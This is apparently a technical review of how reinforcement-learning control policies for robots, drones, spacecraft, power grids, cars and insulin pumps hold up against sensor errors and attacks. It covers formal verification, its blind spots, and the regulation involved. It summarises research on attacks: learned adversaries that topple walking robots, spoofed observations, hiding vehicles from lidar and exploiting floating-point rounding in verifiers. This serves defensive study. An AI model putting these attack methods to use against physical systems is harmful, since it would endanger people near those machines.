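| Bounds through a learned model (CAROL) | High-probability lower bound on expected return | Under 10 steps on Ant, under 20 on HalfCheetah | Learns one | Ant, a four-legged robot |
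| Best guaranteed value (CARRL) | Proven bound on the network's value estimate | One step | No | Pong |
| Randomised smoothing | High-confidence bound on the noisy policy's success rate or return | Whole episode | No, but needs test episodes | Atari games |
| Shields | Proof that actions obey a safety rule | Unlimited | Yes | Mainly small, discrete environments |
| Barrier certificates, set-based training | Proof that no unsafe state is reachable | Unlimited | Yes | 9 state variables, no learned policy |
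| Policy wrapper | Reaches the goal if the fallback does | Unlimited | No, but needs a proven fallback | Four simulated control tasks |
| Verification after safe training (VIA) | Proven bounds on actions, sampled collision check | One step | Only for the collision check | Physical robot, 26 inputs |
| Set-based policy training, then reachability analysis | Proven lower bound on worst-case return | Whole episode (3 to 8 seconds) | Yes | 6 state variables |

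## What a formal proof leaves uncovered

A formal proof about a drone applies to the equations used to model it. The proof assumes that the drone obeys those equations, that every sensor error stays within the assumed set, that the flight lasts no longer than the period analysed, and that the onboard computer gets the same results as exact arithmetic. If any of these assumptions is false, the drone can crash even though the proof is correct.

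### The model

The barrier certificate in the previous section proves that sensor errors of up to ε = 0.1 cannot push the drone 0.35 metres from its target. The proof assumes a mass of 0.05. Suppose the real drone is 10% heavier because it carries a camera. It needs more thrust to hover, and the policy a = −0.02 − 0.5z − 0.3v supplies the extra thrust only when the drone is below its target. Even with accurate sensors, it settles about 0.20 metres too low. If both readings are also 0.1 too high throughout, which is within the error range the proof covers, the drone sinks to about 0.38 metres below its target within two seconds and breaks the proven limit.

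Changing only how often a controller updates can reverse a verification result. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools that verify closed loops. In one benchmark, a neural network must bring a pendulum's angle into a safe range within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that the network does this if it updates the torque every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can analyse only networks that update continuously. With continuous updates, a simulated run from one corner of the starting set misses the safe range.

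Benchmark models also simplify the physics. The ARCH-COMP airplane has a mass of 1 and a gravity of 1, and its equations fold the aerodynamic forces into the forces the controller commands. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stability benchmark that replaces a quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to imitate them, which avoids trigonometric functions. A stability proof for that benchmark does not cover the difference between the imitation and the original equations.

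Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for the assumed model, and suggest reachset conformance as a way to find a suitable one. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every time step, its reachable set contains everything the real system could do. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system.

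To build such a model, engineers start from ordinary equations and measure the real system in a series of tests. They then add an uncertainty set just large enough for the reachable sets to contain every measurement. For the heavier drone, the measured upward acceleration near hover would be about 0.9 m/s² lower than predicted, so the uncertainty set has to allow for that difference. False readings can already cause 0.8 m/s². With a combined 1.7 m/s², the 0.35-metre limit can no longer be proved, so the fitted model removes a false assurance. To restore the proof, the designer has to correct the mass or change the policy.

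This method's weakness is that it relies on a finite number of tests. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* acknowledges that engineers can check conformance for the recorded samples but can't prove it in general. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adds that the probability of covering a new trajectory rises with the number of tests, and that statistical theory can quantify this probability. In the simplest case, the fit sets a single width to the largest deviation in 99 independent test flights. The next flight then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding this width, provided it takes place under the same conditions. This bound doesn't apply to a windy day if all the tests took place in still air.

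So a guarantee about the real drone still depends on sampling. Sampling is easier to justify here than in adversarial training, because a drone's mass doesn't change in response to the proof, while an attacker can look for whatever the samples missed.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) compares three relations, and reachset conformance is also the weakest of them. It requires containment at each time step separately, so a property that links several time steps, such as recovering within a second of any dip, may not carry over from the model to the real system. Reachset conformance is enough for verified performance, because that is the sum of the worst rewards at each step.

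### The perturbation set

The designer chooses the radius ε, and the proof can't show whether the choice was right. Wendl and colleagues use the same radius for every observed quantity. In their navigation task, ε = 0.1 allows an error of 0.1 radians, or about 5.7 degrees, in heading and 0.1 metres in position, but a satellite receiver's position is often off by several metres.

Some benchmark designers choose the size of perturbations by how difficult they make the problem. One VNN-COMP benchmark perturbs the electrical loads given to networks that predict settings for a power grid. Its designers adjusted the size of these perturbations, and the violation they would tolerate, by testing whether projected gradient descent could easily find a violation. They acknowledge that the perturbations do not exactly match physical laws. Adjusting for difficulty is reasonable in a competition, but a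 grid operator would need a perturbation set based on how loads actually vary.

Engineers can choose ε for natural noise from measurements, just as they choose a model's uncertainty set, but they can't do this for an attacker. Someone who controls the altimeter's data cable can report any altitude, so a bound of 0.1 metres is unjustified unless another mechanism rejects larger errors.

Many physical changes also fit only in a very large box around the original picture. If a camera with a 60-degree field of view takes pictures 56 pixels wide, turning it by one degree moves the picture by about one pixel. A pixel at the edge of a dark door in a white wall can then change from black to white. A box that includes the new picture needs an ε close to the full brightness range, so it contains practically every possible picture.

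The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP avoids this problem by keeping the camera movements tiny. It computes the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The robot-arm experiment described earlier used shifts of up to a millimetre and up to a degree, which are 100 and 4,000 times larger.

Another approach is to describe the change with a few numbers and use a second neural network to generate the images. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of this kind for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The combined network has four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can handle four inputs much more easily than thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and a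 real camera may record others, such as when there is rain on the lens.

### The time horizon

Enclosures tend to grow with every step, as Marzari and colleagues note for one widely used method. If each step widened an enclosure by 5%, it would be about 11 times as wide after 50 steps and 40 billion times after 500. A policy that steers the system back to its target counteracts this growth, but not always enough. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, attribute the limited progress on long horizons and high-dimensional systems mainly to the nonlinearity of neural networks.

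The ARCH-COMP benchmark with a pole balanced on a cart shows that verification can be hard when a controller takes many steps. The system has only four state variables, but the controller makes 500 decisions, one every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. Most tools failed on this benchmark. CORA succeeded after reducing the starting range of each variable to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

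No tool has solved a spacecraft docking benchmark that covers 40 seconds with one decision per second. CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", although the simulated flights look stable. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety rule, a speed limit that rises with distance from the target. The spacecraft can start very close to that limit, at worst moving at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach found a proof for an easier version with half the range of starting speeds.

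A proof that covers five seconds gives no guarantee for the sixth. But if every state reachable at the end of those five seconds lies inside the starting set, the same proof applies again, and the guarantee holds indefinitely. To show this, the computed enclosure of the reachable states must shrink back to fit inside the starting set, which is harder to achieve than keeping the enclosure clear of an obstacle.

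### The computation

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may add the same terms in different orders, so the same network can produce different outputs on different machines.

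In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point error to attack robust image classifiers they had trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found inputs for which exact verifiers had given wrong guarantees. Their search started from modified images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports misclassified inputs within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

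*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that fixing the verifier's own rounding is not enough, because a verifier can correctly enclose a network's exact output and still miss an output that the network produces on the machine where it runs. The paper found this problem in every verifier its authors knew of. They expect a solution to need strong assumptions about that machine, including its precision, rounding rules and order of operations.

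A small controller's rounding errors are usually tiny compared with a safety margin of a centimetre, so a proof with such a margin would probably still hold. A network built to exploit rounding is more dangerous. Jia and Rinard showed that anyone who can change the weights or the architecture can also make CROWN, a fast inexact verifier, give wrong results.

Engineers often make larger changes when they deploy a network, such as replacing its weights with 8-bit integers. A proof for the original network does not automatically apply to the converted one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists tools that work with such networks directly, as well as general software verifiers that researchers have applied to neural networks.

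Verifiers also contain bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN, which won, and CORA each gave one. Two benchmarks test for such errors, one with counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

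The organisers also had to change how they judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance, so one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overrule another tool's proof only if it meets the specification exactly in one fixed software environment.

One entry in the competition, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox reported 204 properties as holding and gave only two faulty answers of any kind, but it did not prove any of those properties.

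### How large a system the tools can verify

Verifiers have become much faster at checking single decisions. Checking a property on a well-known set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 300 neurons each, originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition, now allows 116 seconds.

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 main-track tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Network size does not reliably predict difficulty, since some tasks for the largest network change only one pixel, and much smaller image classifiers can be harder. On six seven-layer networks trained to be certifiable, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

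Closed-loop verification is far more limited in scale. The controllers in ARCH-COMP 2026 have at most about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table shows some of the 12 benchmarks.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | All four tools: 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach: 135 s; CORA: 412 s; JuliaReach: no proof |
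| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | All four tools: 2.3 to 32.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | CORA: 33 s; CROWN-Reach: 3,466 s; JuliaReach: no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | No tool |

The quadrotor is the largest system with a proof. CROWN-Reach had to divide its starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only after making the set 100 times narrower in each of six directions, reducing it to a trillionth of its volume. The two navigation rows support Wendl and colleagues' finding that set-based training makes a policy easier to verify.

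These proofs also don't cover the attacks that adversarial training addresses. They allow the starting state to vary but assume that the controller observes the true state at every step. Adding sensor errors would widen the enclosure at each decision, so the results are an optimistic estimate of what the tools could prove about a policy under attack.

The organisers reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the four tools solved essentially the same ones as the year before, though JuliaReach was up to about four times faster.

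### Why walking robots remain out of reach

Closed-loop verification tools do not yet support MuJoCo, the simulator behind Hopper and HalfCheetah. Hopper has 12 state variables, the same number as the ARCH-COMP quadrotor, so the number of state variables is not the main obstacle.

The main difficulty is contact with the ground. A quadrotor follows one set of smooth equations for the whole flight. When Hopper's foot lands, the force on it rises almost instantly, and the robot then moves according to different equations. If the enclosure contains some states in which the foot touches the ground and others in which it is just above it, the tool has to follow both cases. If this happens at 20 steps, there are about a million combinations. Merging the cases keeps the number down but makes the enclosure larger. Hopper's episodes are also longer, at up to 1,000 decisions compared with 50 for the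 quadrotor.

MuJoCo also computes contact forces by solving an optimisation problem at every time step, while the ARCH-COMP tools require explicit equations of motion. Someone would have to write a simpler model of the contacts and show that it encloses the simulator's behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes finding correct and useful abstractions of the environment as an open challenge for reinforcement learning in general.

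Researchers have made progress on simpler kinds of contact. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) models a robot touching an object as a system that switches between several sets of linear equations, and checks the model's reachable sets against measurements from a real robot. A running robot with a neural network policy is much harder to analyze, because its motion is nonlinear and it makes and breaks contact at every stride.

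### Checking the assumptions

Defenders of verification reply that a proof at least makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can check them. Before take-off, they can weigh the drone, measure the altimeter's error, time the control loop, and run the network on the actual flight computer. During flight, a monitor can compare each reading with the range predicted by the reachability analysis. A reading outside that range shows that some assumption is false, and the drone can switch to a backup controller.

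Formal verification and adversarial training both depend on a simulator and a chosen ε, but the robustness of an adversarially trained policy also depends on how close the training attacks came to the worst case. An engineer cannot measure this before take-off, which is a good argument for verification over adversarial training alone.

But monitoring is least reliable against a deliberate attacker. The drone can't measure the altimeter's error directly because it has no true altitude to compare the reading with. A second altimeter helps, because if the two readings differ by more than 0.2 metres, at least one must be off by more than 0.1 metres. If they agree, both could still be wrong by the same amount, for example because the attacker controls the cable that carries both signals.

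## Which safety-critical deployments are exposed

A false sensor reading does little harm if a person or a backup controller can correct the result in time. The missing guarantee therefore matters much more in some deployments than in others. A deployment is exposed when most of these conditions hold:

- The learned policy acts directly on a physical process instead of advising a person.
- Noise or an attacker can change the readings that the policy receives.
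- Errors build up faster than people can step in.
- No independent safety layer limits the policy's actions.
- Nobody has a model good enough to prove that the whole closed loop is safe.

An attacker who can alter the readings may need little more than recordings of the task being done safely, possibly by some other controller. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker uses such recordings to train a substitute policy, then uses the substitute to search within the radius ε for a harmful change to each new observation. The attacker has no copy of the real policy and sends it no test inputs, so keeping the network's weights secret would not stop the attack.

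Human supervision can also be weaker than it looks. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) points out that a remote operator often relies on the same lidar and camera data as the robot. If an attacker edits an obstacle out of the video, the operator misses it too.

Marzari and colleagues consider the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to using reinforcement learning where failures have serious consequences. So most of the policies below are in trials or simulation, and few are in regular service.

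### Walking robots and robot arms

Policies trained by reinforcement learning already control walking robots outdoors. One of them controlled the four-legged robot ANYmal in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in tunnels and caves, which ANYmal's team won.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained attackers against ANYmal policies by reinforcement learning. They began in simulation with a simple policy that walks without any view of the terrain. The attacker could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with random pushes of this size caused no falls in 1,000 trials, but the learned attacker made the robot fall every time. (Pushes are not false observations, but the gap between random and chosen disturbances arises in the same way.)

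Shi and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to knock the simulated robot over using a joystick. Only three succeeded within the five minutes each was given, taking 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned attacker took 1.38 seconds, even though it was limited to five changes per second and had no access to the joint readings. Experts testing this policy manually would probably have judged it robust.

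The attacker's goal mattered as much as its skill. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the attacker for lowering the policy's reward, it never caused a fall. A fallen robot receives zero reward, while one that walks badly keeps collecting penalties, so the attacker lowered the total further by keeping the robot upright. A test that measures only lost return can therefore miss falls, which are the accidents that matter most.

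The competition policy was harder to defeat. Shi and colleagues allowed three kinds of attack: errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own orientation, hostile steering commands, and forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet. In simulation, no single kind of attack within these limits made the robot fall, but any two together did. On the physical robot, orientation errors combined with hostile commands destabilised it on flat ground. The attack failed when the researchers reduced the orientation errors to 2 degrees.

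An error of 3 degrees is realistic, since motion-capture measurements showed that ANYmal's orientation estimate can be off by almost that much on a flat indoor floor. But the attack also required a particular sequence of errors and matching hostile commands, which natural noise is much less likely to produce.

Shi and colleagues then retrained the competition policy with the learned attacker present in 5% of simulated runs. New attackers failed to make the retrained robot fall, even with orientation errors of 5 degrees, and it followed commands about as accurately as before. But an earlier experiment with the simple policy is a reason for caution, because the attacker used in retraining could push sideways from only one side, and the robot fell again once a new attacker could push from the other.

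Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, found a similar contrast on the Unitree G1, a two-legged robot with 29 joints. Their attacker could alter the robot's sensor readings, its commanded actions and the strength of its motors. It also learned when to attack. It was mostly inactive on flat ground, then attacked as the robot stepped onto a staircase. The table gives the share of simulated runs the robot completed under random and learned perturbations, with the same limits on both.

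| Training | Under random perturbations | Under learned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random perturbations | 94.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Training on random perturbations is the standard way to prepare a walking policy for the real world, but here it gave no protection against a learned attacker. On a physical robot that nobody was attacking, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 85% of 20 attempts on stairs and 90% of 20 attempts on slopes, compared with 45% and 55% for the policy trained on random perturbations. These results are good evidence that adversarial training helps with natural variation. The 95.7% is weaker evidence of security, because a new kind of attacker might succeed much more often.

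Walking robots are also hard to protect with a safety layer. A wheeled robot, such as the Clearpath Jackal that He and colleagues tested, can brake, but a walking robot that stops mid-stride may fall over. Filtering the sensor readings is another option, but attackers can adapt. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes repeated rounds of attack and defence on a humanoid. The defender's filter rejected large tilt readings, and a later attack kept its false rotation readings just below the defender's threshold.

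A proof for the whole closed loop is far off. ANYmal's competition policy has 341 inputs, while the largest controller in the ARCH-COMP verification contest has 12. Contact with the ground also causes the difficulties described in the previous section. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the complexity that makes learned robot policies useful enough to work alongside people also makes it hard to justify confidence in them.

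Robot arms are usually less exposed, because most can stop and hold their position, and industrial arms often have separate limits on speed and force. The camera-shift experiments described earlier used a simulated arm that learned from demonstrations, so they are not evidence about reinforcement learning in factories.

### Spacecraft

Policies trained by reinforcement learning controlled two spacecraft in short trials in 2025. In both cases, a separate safety layer could take control away from the policy.

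The earlier trial took place aboard the International Space Station on 27 May. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, used a policy to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that moves through the cabin with electric fans. The robot attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. During the first attempt to dock, its position error exceeded a preset limit, so the software automatically switched to Astrobee's ordinary controller, which held the robot in place. A second attempt succeeded.

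Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause but suspect that the robot had misjudged its position. If so, an observation error made the policy fail without any attacker. The switch to Astrobee's ordinary controller worked because the software detected the error. That controller depends on the same position estimate, so it would not help against a false position that looked plausible. Chapin and colleagues say future work must provide verifiable safety guarantees, which engineers can already get for conventional spacecraft controllers by mathematical analysis.

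The other trial began on 30 October on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite built by the universities of Würzburg and Berlin. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn the satellite and hold it in a chosen orientation. Once per second, the policy sets the torque of three reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. Speeding one up turns the satellite the opposite way.

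The real wheels behaved worse than the simulated ones. They sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on. They could also stick near zero speed, and one speed reading jumped by about 185 rpm although the satellite's motion did not change. The policy still brought the satellite to within one degree of its target on every axis in all seven repetitions of a test manoeuvre. Each repetition took 44 to 96 seconds, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation.

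This is encouraging evidence about natural faults, but it comes from a small number of manoeuvres, and nobody attacked the sensors. Djebko and colleagues also measured the satellite's orientation with the same gyroscope that the policy used. A steady gyroscope error would have shifted the policy's input and the measured orientation by the same amount.

A program called the Safety Cage ran alongside the policy. It limited the wheels to 1,500 rpm on two axes and 700 on the third, and would have shut the policy off if the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees per second. Shutting the policy off is safe on InnoCube because the solar panels produce enough power even while the satellite tumbles. Operators also limited each experiment to 15 minutes.

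The limits on wheel speed work even if the gyroscope is wrong. Suppose the satellite starts at rest with its wheels stopped. Angular momentum is conserved, so a wheel can give the satellite only as much rotation as it takes up itself:

largest rotation rate = wheel inertia × largest wheel speed / satellite inertia.

With Djebko and colleagues' figures, the bound is about 12 degrees per second on two axes and 24 on the third. It holds for any network and any false gyroscope reading, as long as the wheels stay within their speed limits. It rules out a dangerously rapid spin on two of the three axes, but it does not guarantee that the satellite will point in the right direction.

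Satellite pointing is also a promising candidate for a full closed-loop proof, because the equations of motion are smooth and well known and the policy has only 192 hidden neurons. However, the policy has 39 inputs and makes 100 decisions in a 100-second manoeuvre. No tool in ARCH-COMP could verify a spacecraft docking problem with 40 decisions.

Landing is riskier, because a lander has no safe idle state near the ground. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues simulated a Moon landing with a policy trained on random disturbances, namely outside forces, misaligned thrust and loss of engine efficiency. A learned adversary, held to the same limits and allowed to change the disturbances only gradually, made the landings much less precise. Adversarial training improved results under strong disturbances but made landings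 somewhat less precise under mild ones. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues call their results preliminary and note that conventional guidance still dominates in practice.

### Aircraft and drones

The best-known flight tests used the X-62A (VISTA), a modified F-16. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that developers in a US defence research programme loaded an AI agent onto the aircraft, and that the agent flew multiple sorties against simulated opponents with simulated weapons.

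The X-62A flights provide little evidence about how a policy responds to false observations. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The tests therefore did not include an enemy who jams a radar or sends false signals.

The test conditions also kept the risk low. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists the precautions for testing a neural network controller on the X-62A or a Learjet. A human pilot flies the aircraft into and out of the test area. The aircraft flies only in clear weather and between a minimum and a maximum altitude, so it cannot hit the ground. Engineers plan every scenario and run it in simulation first. A policy in regular service would lose most of these protections.

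A safety filter could replace some of them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew one called Guardrails on the X-62A. It works by checking continuously whether the aircraft could still escape. Suppose the rule is a minimum altitude. The filter simulates a standard recovery, such as levelling off, from the aircraft's current state over the next T seconds. It then computes

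margin = min(smallest distance above the floor during the recovery, safety of the final state).

The second quantity is positive if the recovery ends in a state from which the aircraft can stay safe indefinitely. While the margin is large, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As it shrinks, the filter mixes in more of the recovery manoeuvre, until the manoeuvre completely replaces the pilot's commands.

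Singletary and colleagues ran 14 test scenarios over five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position, and the filter kept the aircraft within them every time. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter that supervised a controller trained by reinforcement learning instead of a human pilot, but only in simulation on a model of the X-62A.

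Like the shields described earlier, Guardrails does not depend on how the policy was trained, but it needs an accurate model of the aircraft and accurate readings of its state.

In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their reinforcement learning policy had won 15 of 25 drone races against three human champions, flying a physical drone with an onboard camera. Nobody could correct an error in time at racing speed, but the drone flew on a closed course, so a crash endangered little besides the drone. Flying a drone over a crowd with the same policy would meet nearly every condition for exposure.

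Attackers may also target a drone's commands rather than its sensor readings. *ASGARD* (2026) describes software attacks that alter the action after the policy has chosen it. It cites earlier work in which adversarial training made a learned adversary's attacks less successful but did not eliminate them. Proofs that cover false observations, like those for the simulated quadrotor, do not cover altered commands unless the verifier adds them to the model.

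### Power grids

Voltage control leaves more time for intervention than flying or walking. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype in a Jiangsu control centre of the Chinese grid company State Grid. The prototype exchanges data with the energy management system every five minutes and computes a control action in under 20 milliseconds. If operators must approve each action, the policy only recommends actions. If the policy acts without approval, operators still have minutes rather than fractions of a second to notice a mistake.

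Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, they tested voltage control on the operator's detailed grid model and on two smaller test grids. They described practical deployment as still at an early stage.

Their agents coped well with ordinary errors. Some trained on models in which every line's resistance to current was wrong by up to 20%, and still performed almost optimally on the correct model of a 200-node grid. On the New England model, an agent corrected every voltage violation in a single step across 5,000 scenarios, including ten combinations of line failures not seen in training. But these scenarios were samples of plausible conditions, and the tests did not search for the most harmful false measurements.

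*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) did run such a search on simulated grids. Its attacks made small changes to the agents' observations and overloaded power lines for more than eight hours in 24-hour tests. Eight hours is ample time for an operator to respond, but the operator may not notice the problem if the control room displays the same false measurements.

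Grids have an independent safety layer of protection relays, which measure current locally and disconnect a dangerously overloaded line whatever the policy commands. The relays protect equipment better than they protect the electricity supply, because the power from a disconnected line shifts to other lines and may overload them.

Existing methods have difficulty even without an attacker. *RL2Grid* (2025), which introduces a set of test problems that researchers designed with grid operators, reports that reinforcement learning still struggles with the uncertainty, long time horizons and hard physical limits of real grids.

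### Road vehicles and medical dosing

The largest road test with a clearly documented role for reinforcement learning took place near Nashville in November 2022. A university-led project put 100 cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 to smooth out stop-and-go waves. Learned policies adjusted each car's speed through its cruise control while a driver sat at the wheel. Driverless taxi companies disclose much less about which parts of their systems were trained with reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot judge with confidence whether those systems meet the conditions.

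Cars clearly meet the condition that attackers can reach the sensors. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites an experiment in which attackers hid five real vehicles from a lidar that used randomised timing and identifiable pulses to resist such attacks. Hiding a vehicle changes the sensor data far more than the small perturbations that adversarial training usually covers. At motorway speed, a car travels about 30 metres per second, so a distracted driver may not react in time. An emergency brake helps only if it uses a different sensor from the one under attack.

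Reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage in medical dosing. Automatic insulin pumps on the market mainly use conventional control algorithms. In 2023, Guangyu Wang and colleagues reported a trial in *Nature Medicine* of a reinforcement learning system that recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The patients' average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, but the trial had no control group, and doctors supervised the treatment.

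A pump that ran such a policy without supervision would be more exposed. Glucose sensors are often off by around 10%, and nobody can remove insulin once it is injected. A fixed maximum dose would be a simple safeguard, but a dose below it can still be too high for a patient whose glucose is already low. A closed-loop proof would need a model that covers differences in how patients respond and changes in one patient from day to day.

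### Where the exposure is greatest

| Deployment | Furthest stage | Time before an error becomes dangerous | Protection outside the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | Competitions and field trials | About a second | Weak, since stopping can cause a fall |
| Racing drones | Races on a closed course | Under a second | Distance from people |
| Road vehicles | Trial with 100 cars | Seconds | Driver, emergency braking |
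| Crewed aircraft | Test flights | Seconds | Pilot, altitude limits, safety filter |
| Spacecraft | Two short trials | Seconds to minutes | Automatic shut-off or backup controller |
| Power grids | Prototype in a control centre | Minutes to hours | Operators, protection relays |
| Insulin dosing | Trial with 16 patients | Up to hours | Doctors, dose limits |

Walking robots that work near people are the most exposed. Their policies act directly, the robots can fall within seconds, and neither a simple safety layer nor a closed-loop proof is available. Autonomous drones would be similarly exposed if they flew over people. Although nobody can reach satellites to repair them, they are much better protected because many can safely do nothing for a while.

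All the attacks on policies described here took place in simulation or in staged tests. Astrobee's failed docking was a real failure, but it had no attacker and its cause remains uncertain. The lack of field attacks among these examples is only weak evidence of safety, because attackers have had few policies in service to target.

### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

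The article sets no perturbation radius or acceptable failure rate, and does not require a proof. Documented tests against strong attacks and a fallback such as InnoCube's Safety Cage could therefore plausibly satisfy it. Attack tests without a fallback would be a weaker case. European technical standards should add more detail, and the Act presumes that a developer who follows the official ones complies with the requirements they cover.

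These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including safety components of electricity supply. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or civil aircraft, which have their own safety laws, and the Act excludes military systems such as an armed successor to the X-62A.

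In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable, meaning that small input changes cause only small output changes, across the whole range of conditions in which it will operate. Applicants must also verify that the model is robust in adverse conditions. Attack tests can help show robustness, but they are poorly suited to verifying stability across the whole range because they check only individual points. The paper deals with supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Even complete evidence under this guidance would not by itself clear a learned flight controller for service.

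ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on neural network robustness, distinguishes most clearly between tests and proofs. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, empirical and formal methods, and attack tests fit among the empirical ones. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to establish properties such as stability over a defined set of inputs, which failed attacks cannot establish. But the series is voluntary and lets the user choose the properties and input sets. It also covers only the network, not the vehicle or robot around it, so a developer could follow Part 2 fully and still have a guarantee only for individual steps.
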